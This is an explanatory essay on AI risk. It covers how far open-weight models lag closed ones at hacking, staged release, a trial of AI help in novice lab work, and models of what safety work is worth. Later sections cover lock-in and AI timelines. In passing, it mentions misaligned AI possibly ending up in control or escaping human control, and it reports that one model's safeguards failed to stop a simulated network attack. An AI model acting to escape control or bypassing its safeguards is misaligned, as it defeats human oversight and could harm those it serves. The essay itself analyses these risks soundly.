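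In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. To measure the lag on each day, its researchers found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. They compared the models on an index that combines many benchmarks, and recalculated it on random resamples of the scores to allow for uncertainty. An open-weight model counted as having caught up with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of these recalculations.

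That is a lenient test. If the open-weight model's best-estimate score had to be higher, the lag would be six months. Even six months may understate the lag, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, and companies don't always release their most capable closed models.

Other measurements give different lags. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. On December 3, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found a lag of 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon Ergo. Defenders would prepare quite differently for a three-month lag than for an eight-month one, but on any of these figures, models that can do most of what today's best closed models can do will be available to download within a year.

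*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK's AI Security Institute published in July 2026, found that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models at hacking. The institute tested models on 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty and on longer attacks against simulated company networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as closed models from four months earlier. On the longer attacks, it got about as far as a model from almost seven months earlier. In 2025, the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months.

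The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. One long simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though the cheapest model made less progress.

These results apply only to hacking, and the simulated networks had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI staff also made no special effort to get the most out of the open-weight models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. GLM-5.2 matched models from before April 2026, when two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, brought some of the largest jumps AISI had seen. AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps.

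Later evidence doesn't show the gap continuing to close. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry finds that GLM-5.3 scores as well on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. In July, CAISI (2026) and its British counterpart found that another Chinese model, Kimi K3, performed well below the newest closed models. But TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 completed a simulated network attack, that its safeguards didn't stop it from trying, and that its developer has since released the weights.

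A lag measures how soon many people will have a capability, but not whether that capability is enough to cause a catastrophe. Criminals with a better hacking tool might empty bank accounts or shut down a hospital. Shutting down a hospital could kill people, but the deaths wouldn't come near Bostrom's threshold of 15% of the world's population.

### What defenders can do in a few months

Suppose a closed model gains the ability to find a certain kind of software flaw in January, and an open-weight model gains it in July. If developers use the closed model to find the flaw in their own product, publish a fix in March and get customers to install it by June, the open-weight model won't help attackers exploit that flaw. But a factory that hasn't updated its machines in ten years would still be exposed. The six-month lag therefore protects only defenders who install fixes in time, and faster updates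 would help as much as a longer lag.

Staged release is meant to give defenders this time. The developer first gives a new model to a limited group, such as the makers of widely used software, and releases it more widely later or with stronger safeguards. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, which it announced on April 7, 2026, and restricted to selected partners through a program called Project Glasswing. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported a significant improvement on multi-step attacks. According to SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*, Anthropic expected many others to develop comparable models within six to twelve months, so it knew roughly how little time the restriction would give defenders. OpenAI later did something similar with GPT-5.6, keeping its strongest defensive capabilities for members of a trusted-access program.

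The period of exclusive access appears to have been real. Drew Dennison of the security company Semgrep told SC Media that no open-weight model was close to Mythos at turning flaws into working attacks, although GLM-5.2 had beaten Anthropic's coding agent at detecting one common type of flaw. He also found that the software built around a model affected results more than the choice of model did. This makes the lag harder to rely on, because attackers may be able to get more out of an old model without waiting for a new one.

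In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) describes a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures that people had begun to call "Black October". He cites a report that emergency security teams were under strain, but takes this as a sign that the system was working, because more people were finding and fixing flaws. He expects the number of known flaws to keep rising for a long time before it levels off.

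His reading is reasonable but hard to check. Developers can fix a flaw once it is disclosed, but attackers can also use the disclosure to target machines whose owners haven't installed the fix. The number of disclosures would rise whether defenders were winning or losing. A better measure would compare the damage attackers do in the following year with the time owners take to install fixes.

Staged release also has limits that better patching can't remove. Small firms and hospitals outside the chosen group must wait for others to protect them. And if a rival releases an equally capable open-weight model early, the waiting period ends for everyone, so staged release depends partly on cooperation between developers, which they also find difficult in other areas.

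In biology, defenders can also act before a capability spreads, but they need to control materials as well as information. Many laboratories order custom DNA from specialist companies, which can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This screening works whether or not the customer had help from AI, but it works less well if some companies don't check or if laboratories can make the DNA themselves. Bostrom therefore suggests limiting DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored providers, so that people can't buy their own machines.

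### A trial in a biology laboratory

AI models do well on written biology tests, sometimes better than experts, but laboratory work also takes practical skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of whether AI gives novices that skill. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, each worked alone on five tasks that together modeled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers provided a fully equipped laboratory and used a harmless virus as a stand-in.

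The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use it with the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models' safety filters were switched off. Everyone received safety training and a four-hour lesson on using AI, but no instruction in biology. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

The main measure was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did (5.2%), as did five in the internet group, who worked without AI (6.6%). That difference could easily be due to chance. One of the three tasks was growing cells, at which 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

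Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in an unplanned analysis and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI lowering the success rate by about a quarter or more than doubling it. The models often gave participants wrong answers on the harder tasks, and novices may not know enough to spot such errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show manual techniques.

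The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 chatbots didn't turn most beginners into capable virologists in two months, but weak evidence about smaller effects. The researchers had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks, and far fewer did. With so few successes, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of finishing.

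The trial's result also may not hold for later models. Participants could use GPT-5 only in the last two weeks, and by April 2026 OpenAI had released GPT-5.5, which scores about eight points higher on Epoch AI's index. Later users may also have tools designed for laboratory work, or be more skilled at getting help from AI. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. They also didn't test trained biologists or teams, who might benefit more than a beginner working alone.

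In other ways, though, the trial made the work easier than it would be for a real attacker. The researchers supplied the equipment and materials, and participants didn't have to combine the separate tasks into a complete process. Finishing all five tasks would therefore not show that someone could set up a laboratory and make a dangerous virus. Repeating the trial every year with new models would show whether this practical barrier is falling, which no written test can do.

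### Whether biology has a floor

Someone who thinks a malicious catastrophe is certain can accept everything above about software and still argue that biology is different. A company can send a software fix to millions of computers in a day, and an owner can restore a damaged machine from a backup, but nobody can do either for a human body. A vaccine takes months to develop, test and manufacture, and then people have to agree to take it. Meanwhile, an infection can spread on its own. If attackers have such a lasting advantage, a warning of four to seven months may achieve very little, and the yearly risk may never fall below some level above zero.

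Bostrom imagines a biological agent that five semi-skilled people could make in a year and that could kill billions after a single release. Only one group would have to succeed, and he thinks civilization would probably be destroyed within a few years if it stayed in the semi-anarchic condition. If a nuclear bomb took the same effort to make, most cities might survive, because each bomb destroys only one place. He also accepts that developing protective technologies faster is not enough by itself if attackers would still have the advantage after both sides had developed every technology they could.

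But Bostrom's scenario is hypothetical, and although people may be hard to protect after a release, an attacker must first make the weapon. Making a biological weapon requires materials, equipment and practical skill. Each failed attempt takes time and creates another chance of getting caught, whereas a hacker can copy a program for free and try again within seconds. The low completion rates in the 2025 trial, even with a laboratory provided, suggest that these obstacles are substantial. They also give governments opportunities to intervene well before a release.

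Bostrom points out that a vulnerability can close as well as open. At first, only specialists in a particular kind of laboratory may be able to use a new technique. Screening the people who work there could then reduce the risk for several years, giving governments time to prepare more lasting protections, such as better monitoring for outbreaks. Cleaner indoor air and stocks of good masks would slow many airborne infections, including new ones that nobody predicted.

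This reply doesn't show that defense will win in biology. AI could help with the practical work too, and automated laboratories could remove some of the need for skilled hands. Screening will also miss some orders, so the yearly risk may well have a floor above zero. The level of that floor matters more than whether it exists. If the risk stayed at 1% a year, humanity would have about a 37% chance of getting through a century, while at 0.01% it would have about a 90% chance of getting through a thousand years. Which figure is closer to the truth depends partly on measures that governments and laboratories have yet to take.

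## What safety work is worth when doom or success looks nearly certain

A p(doom) figure already includes a guess about what everyone will do, so it can't show what safety work is worth. The value of that work depends on how much the chance of catastrophe would change if people did more or less of it, and on how much the future would be worth if they survived.

### Three groups of cases

Imagine 100 equally likely ways the coming decades could go. In some, AI ends in catastrophe whatever people do, perhaps because controlling superintelligent AI is too hard for anyone and no government would ever agree to stop. In others, it ends well whatever people do, because AI turns out to be easy to control. In the rest, the outcome depends on what people do, and safety work has value only in these cases.

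Suppose that of 100 possible cases, 50 end badly and 50 end well, whatever anyone does. Safety work would then change nothing, even though a forecaster who knows this will put p(doom) at 50%, which makes it sound like a good time to help.

Suppose that out of 100 cases, 40 end badly regardless of effort, 3 end well regardless, and 57 depend on effort. On the present course, people will do enough in only 2 of those 57, so p(doom) is 95%. The greatest possible effort would lower it to 40%.

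Near-certain success can also depend on effort. Suppose that out of 100 cases, 1 ends badly and 39 end well whatever people do, while the other 60 end well only if people do enough safety work. If people are on course to do enough in 59 of those 60, more work could save only one more case, but abandoning the work would lose 59. In the same way, flying is safe partly because mechanics keep inspecting the planes.

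| p(doom) | With no safety work | On the present course | With the greatest possible effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing turns on effort | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Near-certain doom | 97% | 95% | 40% |
| Near-certain success | 61% | 2% | 1% |

People usually give only the middle figure when they state a p(doom). Someone deciding whether to work on safety also needs the other two, which are harder to estimate because they concern things people probably won't do.

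She also needs to know how much of the difference she could make herself. If saving the 55 cases in the second example took 10,000 people, each would contribute 0.0055 percentage points on average. With eight billion people alive, that is about 440,000 lives in expectation. Her own contribution could be much smaller, or even negative if her work mainly helped companies build dangerous systems sooner.

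Lukas Gloor applies similar reasoning to alignment research, which tries to give AI systems the goals their designers intend. In a comment on Philip Trammell's *Which World Gets Saved* (2018), he suggests that this research matters most in worlds where alignment is neither too hard nor too easy. In those worlds, some developers would build misaligned AI unless the researchers helped. He concludes that the research becomes more valuable if people also spread awareness of safety and build careful teams at the front of the field.

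### Two models of effort

How much a given amount of work achieves may depend on how likely survival already is. One model measures progress in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is here the chance of survival. A 50% chance has log-odds of 0, a 99% chance about 4.6, and a 1% chance about −4.6. If some work adds a small amount d to the log-odds, the chance of survival rises by roughly

d × p(1 − p)

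The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 50% and 0.0099 when p is 1% or 99%. The same work therefore achieves only about 4% as much at those extremes as at 50%.

In the other model, work removes a fixed share f of the risk. This raises the chance of survival by f × (1 − p), which is largest when doom is nearly certain. The table compares work that adds 0.1 to the log-odds with work that removes 10% of the risk.

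| Chance of survival before | Gain from adding 0.1 to the log-odds | Gain from removing 10% of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 points | 9.9 points |
| 50% | 2.5 points | 5.0 points |
| 99% | 0.09 points | 0.10 points |

The models give almost the same results when survival is nearly certain, but they differ by a factor of about 95 when doom is nearly certain, so the choice between them matters mainly to pessimists.

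The log-odds model fits a problem of unknown difficulty. Suppose people survive if they do enough work, but nobody knows how much is enough, and the plausible amounts form a bell-shaped curve. Extra work then helps only if people would otherwise have fallen just short. That is unlikely when survival looks 1% likely, because the work needed is probably far more than people have done. It is also unlikely when survival looks 99% likely, because people have almost certainly done enough already.

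If survival requires several things to go right, making one of them more likely helps less when the others are unlikely. With five independent requirements, each 40% likely to be met, the chance of meeting all five is about 1%, and raising one requirement to 50% adds only about 0.26 percentage points. If each requirement is 87% likely to be met, the overall chance is about 50%, and raising one to 97% adds about 5.7 points.

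It is better to model a safeguard as removing a fixed share of the risk if it works equally often however large the danger is. Suppose an asteroid is 99% likely to hit the Earth, and a mission to deflect it has a 10% chance of working regardless of how likely the impact is. The mission then prevents disaster in 9.9 cases out of 100.

But safeguards against one danger among several don't fit this model. If humanity faces five independent dangers, each with a 60% chance of killing everyone, its chance of survival is about 1%. Removing one danger raises that to only 2.6%, because the other four remain. Before applying the second model to AI, a pessimist should therefore check whether a safeguard would stop the catastrophe or only one of several routes to it.

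The value of safety work also depends on how much people have already done. *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost effective* describes a model in which spending lowers risk but each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. In that model, the first projects may be the most useful if a risk is high because people have neglected it. In the log-odds model, by contrast, early projects achieve little when survival looks very unlikely, but each makes the next more valuable.

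Somebody who can't tell which model is right should weight each model's estimate by how likely she thinks that model is, rather than use only the gloomier one. If she gives the log-odds model a 90% chance of being right and the fixed-share model 10%, then at a 1% chance of survival she should expect the work in the table to add about 1.1 percentage points. That is about ten times the gain under the log-odds model alone, and nearly all of it comes from the fixed-share model, which she thinks is probably wrong.

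### "Death with Dignity"

On April 1, 2022, Yudkowsky argued in a post known as "Death with Dignity" that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem. He thought people might struggle to keep working when "doubling our chances of survival will only take them from 0% to 0%", so he proposed that they instead aim to help humanity die with more dignity, which he measured by humanity's log-odds of survival. On this scale, a project that doubles a tiny chance of survival adds one bit of dignity, even if the chance still rounds to zero.

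Ladish writes in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* that he had, on other days, heard Yudkowsky say basically everything in the post, although its title and date suggest a joke and its ending plays on this.

Log-odds make it easier to see how small contributions add up. If the chance of survival starts at 1% and each project doubles the odds, the first project raises the chance to about 2%, the second to about 4%, and the seventh to about 56%. The first project adds one percentage point and the seventh adds 17, but the seventh could not have added that much without the previous six. Yudkowsky accepted that enough such contributions could in principle save everyone, though he told readers not to expect it.

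He also wrote that he had worked hardest when survival seemed about 50% likely, and that he was now working a little less hard. That fits the log-odds model, in which the same effort raises the chance of survival most when that chance is 50%. Even at 1%, the stakes may make a small gain worth a lot of work.

Much of the post warns against assuming that convenient possibilities are true. Someone with a clever plan that will probably fail may reason that everyone dies if it fails, so she might as well act as though it will work. Yudkowsky objected that people rarely do this only once. They keep meeting unwelcome facts and assuming them away, until they are planning for a world that almost certainly doesn't exist. After three such assumptions, each with a 20% chance of being true, the plan applies to only 0.8% of cases. He also thought that desperate plans often do harm, and that they take resources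 from people who could respond to unexpected good luck.

Ladish accepts the strategy but wants a different attitude. In the card game *Magic: The Gathering*, a player who is losing badly can "play to her outs" by working out which cards she could still draw to win and preparing for them, however unlikely they are. She knows she will probably lose, but she doesn't settle for losing by less. Ladish says that for AI this might mean spending most of the time looking for outs, such as alignment methods that might work, talented researchers, or policies that would slow the race.

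His advice sounds similar to what Yudkowsky warned against, but he distinguishes between assuming something because it is comforting and working on something that must succeed for people to survive. Suppose survival requires a technical solution, an international agreement and good security, each with an independent 20% chance. A researcher who raises the first to 30% raises the overall chance from 0.8% to 1.2%, a gain of 0.4 points. If she assumes that the other two will succeed, she will think she has gained ten points, 25 times the true gain. She can reasonably choose to work on the technical problem in either case, but if she believes the inflated figure, she might accept risks or sacrifices that the true gain doesn't justify.

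Ladish also thinks "dying with dignity" sounds like giving up. We can't tell from the arithmetic which phrase keeps people working, because that depends on psychology.

MIRI's later strategy can be seen as a search for a way to avert doom that might still work. By 2024, MIRI had put policy and communications ahead of technical alignment research, as it explains in that year's communications strategy. It thought that persuading governments to halt frontier AI development worldwide would be hard but was still the most viable path, though how hard is unknown.

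### When the next century is dangerous too

Surviving this century is worth less if humanity will probably die in the next one. In *High risk, low reward*, David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, uses this point against people who think that existential risk this century is very high, say 20%, and that reducing it is astronomically valuable, far more so than fighting poverty. He argues that the first belief undermines the second, even though they seem to support each other.

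In his simplest model, each century that humanity survives is worth the same amount, v. Each century carries the same risk of extinction, r, and nothing after extinction has any value. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20%, this comes to the value of four centuries. At 0.1%, it comes to 999.

Now suppose some work cuts this century's risk by a share f, from r to (1 − f)r, without affecting later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. If humanity survives, it gains the value of this century plus the expected value of everything afterward, which is the same as before because the risk never changes:

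v + v(1 − r)/r = v/r

So the work is worth fr × v/r, which equals fv and doesn't depend on r. Halving a 20% risk prevents ten percentage points of risk to a future worth five centuries, a gain of half a century. Halving a 2% risk prevents only one point, but the future is then worth 50 centuries, so the gain is the same.

Safety work that removes a fixed share of the risk, such as a tenth, raises the chance of survival most when risk is high, but in Thorstad's model it adds the same value at any level of risk. If the work instead removes a fixed number of percentage points, it is worth less when the risk is higher. Cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth 0.05v when the risk is 20% and 0.5v when it is 2%.

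The university publicized the paper as *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023). That headline is misleading, because Thorstad's argument is about the value of reducing risk, and he doesn't claim that optimism reduces it. He denies that cutting risk has astronomical value but allows that it "may yet be valuable". A tenth of the value of a century is roughly ten years of life for everyone on Earth.

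### A short period of danger

The result changes if the danger is temporary. Thorstad considers a "time of perils", Carl Sagan's phrase, in which risk stays high for some number of centuries and then falls permanently to a low level. Suppose the risk is 20% a century for two centuries and 0.1% a century afterward. Removing a tenth of this century's risk raises the chance of surviving it by two percentage points. Humanity then has an 80% chance of surviving the second century, after which its expected future is worth 999v, where v is the value of one century. The work is worth about 0.02 × 0.8 × 999v, or 16v, which is 160 times its value under constant risk.

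This value falls quickly as the dangerous period gets longer. With the same risks, the work is worth about 8v if the period lasts five centuries, 2.8v if it lasts ten and 0.4v if it lasts twenty. Thorstad compares this to a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only a weekend, she has a 64% chance of surviving and should try hard to survive. If it lasts a year, she will almost certainly die whatever she does, so she might do better to enjoy the time she has.

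Thorstad's formula also shows when near-certain doom makes work more valuable and when it makes it less so. Apart from a small term, the value of removing a share f of this century's risk is

f × r(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × (value of the safe future)

If the danger lasts one century, safety work is worth most when the risk r is close to 100%. Removing a tenth of a 99% risk would then be worth about 99v, because anyone who survives is safe. If the danger lasts two centuries at the same level, the value falls to about 1v, because the survivors will almost certainly die in the second century. A pessimist therefore needs to know whether surviving the arrival of superintelligent AI would end the danger or only lead to another.

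Thorstad doubts that the danger will end soon. Pessimists think risk is high because technology has become so powerful, and it will keep getting more powerful. He finds the hope that humanity will grow wiser too vague. He takes more seriously Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic argument that richer societies will spend more on safety as they value extra consumption less. But in Aschenbrenner's model risk comes from consumption, whereas the risks from rogue AI and engineered diseases come mainly from new technology. Countries may also spend too little on safety because each would rather let others pay for it.

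However, Thorstad does not examine the argument that matters most for AI, which is that advanced AI might end the time of perils, for example by putting civilization under a single authority that could manage every other risk. He mentions this in a footnote and says it needs more space than one paper allows. Like Bostrom's universal surveillance, such an authority could bring lock-in.

*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, which replies to a companion paper, argues that safety work can be very valuable even if lasting safety is unlikely. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a state with almost no risk is possible, and, if it is, a 10% chance that humanity would reach it after surviving the present danger. Safety work would then be worth one-hundredth as much as if lasting safety were guaranteed. If the future could hold 10⁵² people, that reduction makes little difference.

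The reasoning about mixtures is sound, and it holds without such huge numbers. Someone who gives a 10% chance to the two-century time of perils and a 90% chance to constant risk should value the work at about 1.7v, or 17 times its value under constant risk alone. The larger figures are less persuasive, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous populations could justify almost anything. One commenter objects that the reply also makes the case for safety work depend on people using a dangerous technology well enough to remove all the other dangers. That case won't convince anyone who doubts that superintelligent AI is possible.

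### When success looks nearly certain

A small chance of catastrophe can still matter a lot. A 1% risk of everyone dying amounts to about 80 million deaths in expectation, so reducing that risk by a tenth would prevent eight million expected deaths. In his *Supplement* (2026) to the essay series *Better Futures*, William MacAskill estimates that avoiding a 0.1-percentage-point risk of a catastrophe that would kill everyone in the US would be worth over $1 trillion to Americans. He uses the US government's value of around $10 million for preventing one death, which is based on what people pay to reduce their own risk of dying. The calculation doesn't include future generations.

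If each century will be better than the last, optimists also have more reason than pessimists to reduce existential risk, because low risk makes the future more valuable. Thorstad finds that if value grows steadily, so that the tenth century is worth ten times the first, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 0.5v at a constant risk of 20% per century but 50v at 0.2%, where v is the value of the first century. Riley Harris's *Summary* of the paper describes the case for reducing existential risk as "stronger when the risk is lower".

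This helps only up to a point, because safety work cannot remove more risk than exists. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) makes this point about scenarios in which advanced AI arrives later and the risk of a takeover is lower. If the risk is 0.1%, even perfect safety work raises the chance of survival by only 0.1 percentage points. An optimist might then ask whether other work would do more good.

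### Surviving and flourishing

MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, divides the expected value of the future into two factors. Surviving, S, is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe this century that leaves the future with almost no value. Flourishing, F, is how good the future will be if people avoid such a catastrophe, as a share of the best future they could realistically achieve. The expected value is S × F.

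As survival becomes more certain, more of the remaining room for improvement lies in what survivors do. Suppose the chance of survival (S) is 80% and the future, if we survive, is worth 10% of the best feasible one (F). Both figures are close to MacAskill's estimates. The expected value is then 8% of the best feasible future. Removing every risk to survival would raise it to 10%, a gain of two points. Making the future as good as possible without changing the chance of survival would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, which is 36 times as large. If S is 99% and F is 1%, the gain from improving the future is 9,801 times the gain from ensuring survival.

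His estimate of flourishing is low because he thinks a future could be wonderful by present standards and still fall far short of what is possible. For example, a few people might control most of the world's resources, or societies might lock in mistaken values. Someone sure that AI will bring abundance still has reason to care who controls it and how they use it.

But the ratio depends heavily on how people measure flourishing. If S is still 80% but F is 90%, because a world without war, poverty or disease already counts as 90% of the best feasible future, then removing the risk of catastrophe would gain 18 points and perfecting the future only eight. MacAskill's argument therefore depends on the claim that the best futures are enormously better than very good ones, which many people would question.

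Some people think almost every future will be either close to the best or close to worthless, so the distinction between surviving and flourishing hardly matters. According to Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, one reason is that any society wise enough to survive might move toward the best arrangement. Preventing catastrophe would then be nearly all that mattered. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Guive Assadi reply that the future could be partly good because different groups may divide its resources. They also argue that the view fails once people allow for moral and factual uncertainty.

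Trammell adds that a world that needs rescuing may be worse than the average world. MacAskill illustrates this with two equally likely worlds. A well-run one has a 2% risk of catastrophe and would achieve 19% of the best feasible future, while a badly run one has a 38% risk and would achieve 1%. The average of what they would achieve is 10%. But if a project prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that it did so in the badly run world. A rescued world would therefore achieve only 1.9% in expectation, so the rescue is worth about a fifth of what the average suggests.

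This is a fair warning against using averages, but preventing a catastrophe can also improve the world that survives. Governments that did so through a treaty would still have the treaty and its inspectors afterward. A commenter on Trammell's essay similarly suggests treating a choice to restrain malicious people as evidence that others will restrain them later.

MacAskill's model also assumes that the future is worth having on average. If survivors would probably create more suffering than happiness, raising the chance of survival would make things worse. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse says that he and MacAskill wrote little about such futures to keep their argument focused, not because they consider them very unlikely or unimportant.

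Even if improving the future matters more than ensuring survival, it may be harder. A company can fund alignment research by itself, and a country can stockpile masks for the next pandemic, but rules for sharing resources in space or protecting AI systems that might have feelings would need agreement from many others. MacAskill guesses that work on improving the future is 10 to 100 times less tractable than work on survival, but more neglected by about the same factor. He calls tractability the biggest weakness in his case and concludes only that the two kinds of work have roughly comparable priority.

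## Why an open outcome can make the work urgent

People who say that the future of AI is still open often add that work on it is urgent. But a course that would improve the outcome may still be available next year or next century. An argument for urgency needs five premises:

1. The stakes are very large.
2. The outcome is open to some group.
3. Added work can shift the outcome, or its probability, by enough to matter.
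4. People will have less influence over the outcome later.
5. Waiting would not bring a gain in knowledge or resources large enough to make up for that loss.

If all five are true, people should do the work now. The first three give a reason to do it at some point, but no reason to hurry.

Suppose astronomers find an asteroid that will destroy the Earth in 10,000 years, and space agencies could deflect it. The stakes would be enormous and the work would clearly help, but it could wait. The push needed to deflect an asteroid is roughly inversely proportional to the time left before impact, so waiting a century would increase it by only about 1%, and rockets will probably improve by much more than that. The only urgent task is to keep a good record of the orbit. If the asteroid were due in 20 years, waiting ten years would double the push needed, so the agencies should start at once.

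### Official statements of openness

In January 2025, Yoshua Bengio and an international group of experts published the first International AI Safety Report. "AI does not happen to us; choices made by people determine its future," they wrote, in a line quoted in Global Relay's *First international AI safety report says our choices and judgment are key*. Summarizing their view in a press release, the UK government said that AI's development and potential risks are "not a foregone conclusion" and that outcomes depend on what policymakers choose "both today and in the future". On this view the outcome is open, at least for policymakers, but that doesn't imply that today's choices matter more than later ones, so the same claim would be just as true of the distant asteroid.

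The second report, which Bengio also chaired, came out in February 2026. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), its contributors found that AI had kept improving rapidly, especially at mathematics, coding and working by itself. They still treat the future as open. The Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* notes that they allow for AI progress slowing or leveling off by 2030, and that they make no specific policy recommendations.

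Bengio went further in an interview for the launch, Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), saying that the next step was up to policymakers and that some concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". If dangers are growing faster than safeguards, delay increases the risk. But people won't necessarily have less influence later, since governments might be more willing to act once they have seen some harm.

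### The Collingridge dilemma

In 1980, David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma about controlling technology. When a technology is new, people can change its course easily, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

For example, a city council in 1910 could have reserved wide streets for trams at little cost, but it could not have known how bad traffic would become. By 1960 the council could see the traffic, but thousands of families had bought houses that they could reach only by car. AI could follow the same pattern. A company can easily change its plans for a model before training it. Once hospitals and ministries rely on the model, people know its faults, but withdrawing it would disrupt their work.

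The dilemma gives people reasons both to act early and to wait, because they lose influence over a technology as they learn more about it. Which reason is stronger depends on how fast their influence shrinks and their knowledge grows, which varies by technology. Collingridge advised favoring decisions that people can easily reverse if they turn out badly.

### How lock-in could work

Lock-in is the extreme case of lost influence. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) describes a feature of the long-run future as locked in from a certain time if there is real uncertainty about it before then and much less afterward. Human extinction would be one example. The paper examines whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, would let people lock in a set of values for millions of years.

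No government has ever made its rule permanent. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years. Governments fall because foreign armies invade, leaders die, new technology changes what people believe, or soldiers refuse to defend the regime. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI could remove or weaken each of these causes.

A regime's founders could store their goals in a digital mind, which could say how to apply them to unforeseen cases. Keeping several copies would protect it from damage. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of corruption, the chance that most of them are corrupt is about 0.03% with three copies and 0.001% with five. AI officials and soldiers could carry out the goals, so the regime would not fall if its human supporters changed sides. If some of these systems started to drift from the original values, the regime could restart an old copy of the mind and ask it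 to judge them. If the regime dominated the world's economy and armed forces, it could watch everyone else closely enough to stop a rival from emerging.

Leaving aside aliens, Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. They mean that this is feasible, and they say little about how likely anyone is to do it. They also assume that people will have solved the alignment problem. If people build ever more capable systems without solving it, Finnveden and colleagues expect that misaligned AI could end up in control, and people would lose their influence in a different way.

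In *Weak point in “most important century”* on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky names lock-in as a weak point in his argument that this may be the most important century in history. He describes his discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy" and regrets the lack of an in-depth technical report. *AGI and Lock-in* partly fills that gap, but nobody can test a forecast about the next million years. The case for urgency doesn't depend on such long periods, because a regime that nobody could remove for 150 years would take away the influence of everyone alive today.

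Lock-in might also happen gradually. A government could first make itself secure for a few decades, then use that time to make itself secure for a few centuries. Finnveden and colleagues point out that there may be no definite moment when values become locked in. People who wait for a clear last chance to act might therefore wait too long.

### How soon the time could run out

If advanced AI will reduce people's influence, the urgency of the work depends on when it arrives. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that nobody has enough evidence to pin down the date. He forecasts when AI will be both powerful enough to take over the world if misaligned and doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from three to 100 years away.

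The best-known measurements of the pace of AI progress come from METR, which estimates how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts this at 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The figure has doubled about every 196 days since 2019, and about every 89 days since 2024. In May, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

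A working month is about 160 hours, ten times as long. Reaching that length would take 3.3 more doublings, or about ten months at the faster rate and 21 months at the slower one. But METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so its researchers would need longer tasks to check. In March 2026, they also found that some of their modeling choices had inflated the estimates for recent models by up to about a fifth.

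Ord adds two reasons for caution. Useful work often has to succeed almost every time, and nobody knows how long a task AI can complete with 99% reliability. Two statistical models that fit METR's data about equally well give estimates that differ by a factor of 20. Running a model on longer tasks can also be very expensive. Ord estimates that GPT-5 cost about $13 for each hour of human work on 45-minute tasks but $120 on two-hour tasks, which is what a human engineer costs. He warns that the cost figures for OpenAI's models may be too high. METR's figures also don't measure whether a model would try to escape human control or could succeed.

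OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to its post *Research acceleration* (September 2026). This is a target rather than a forecast, and it comes from a company that benefits from sounding ambitious. But by its own measurements, OpenAI has already built what it calls an automated research intern, which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. If an automated researcher could speed up the development of its successors, governments might have much less time to respond after 2028 than before.

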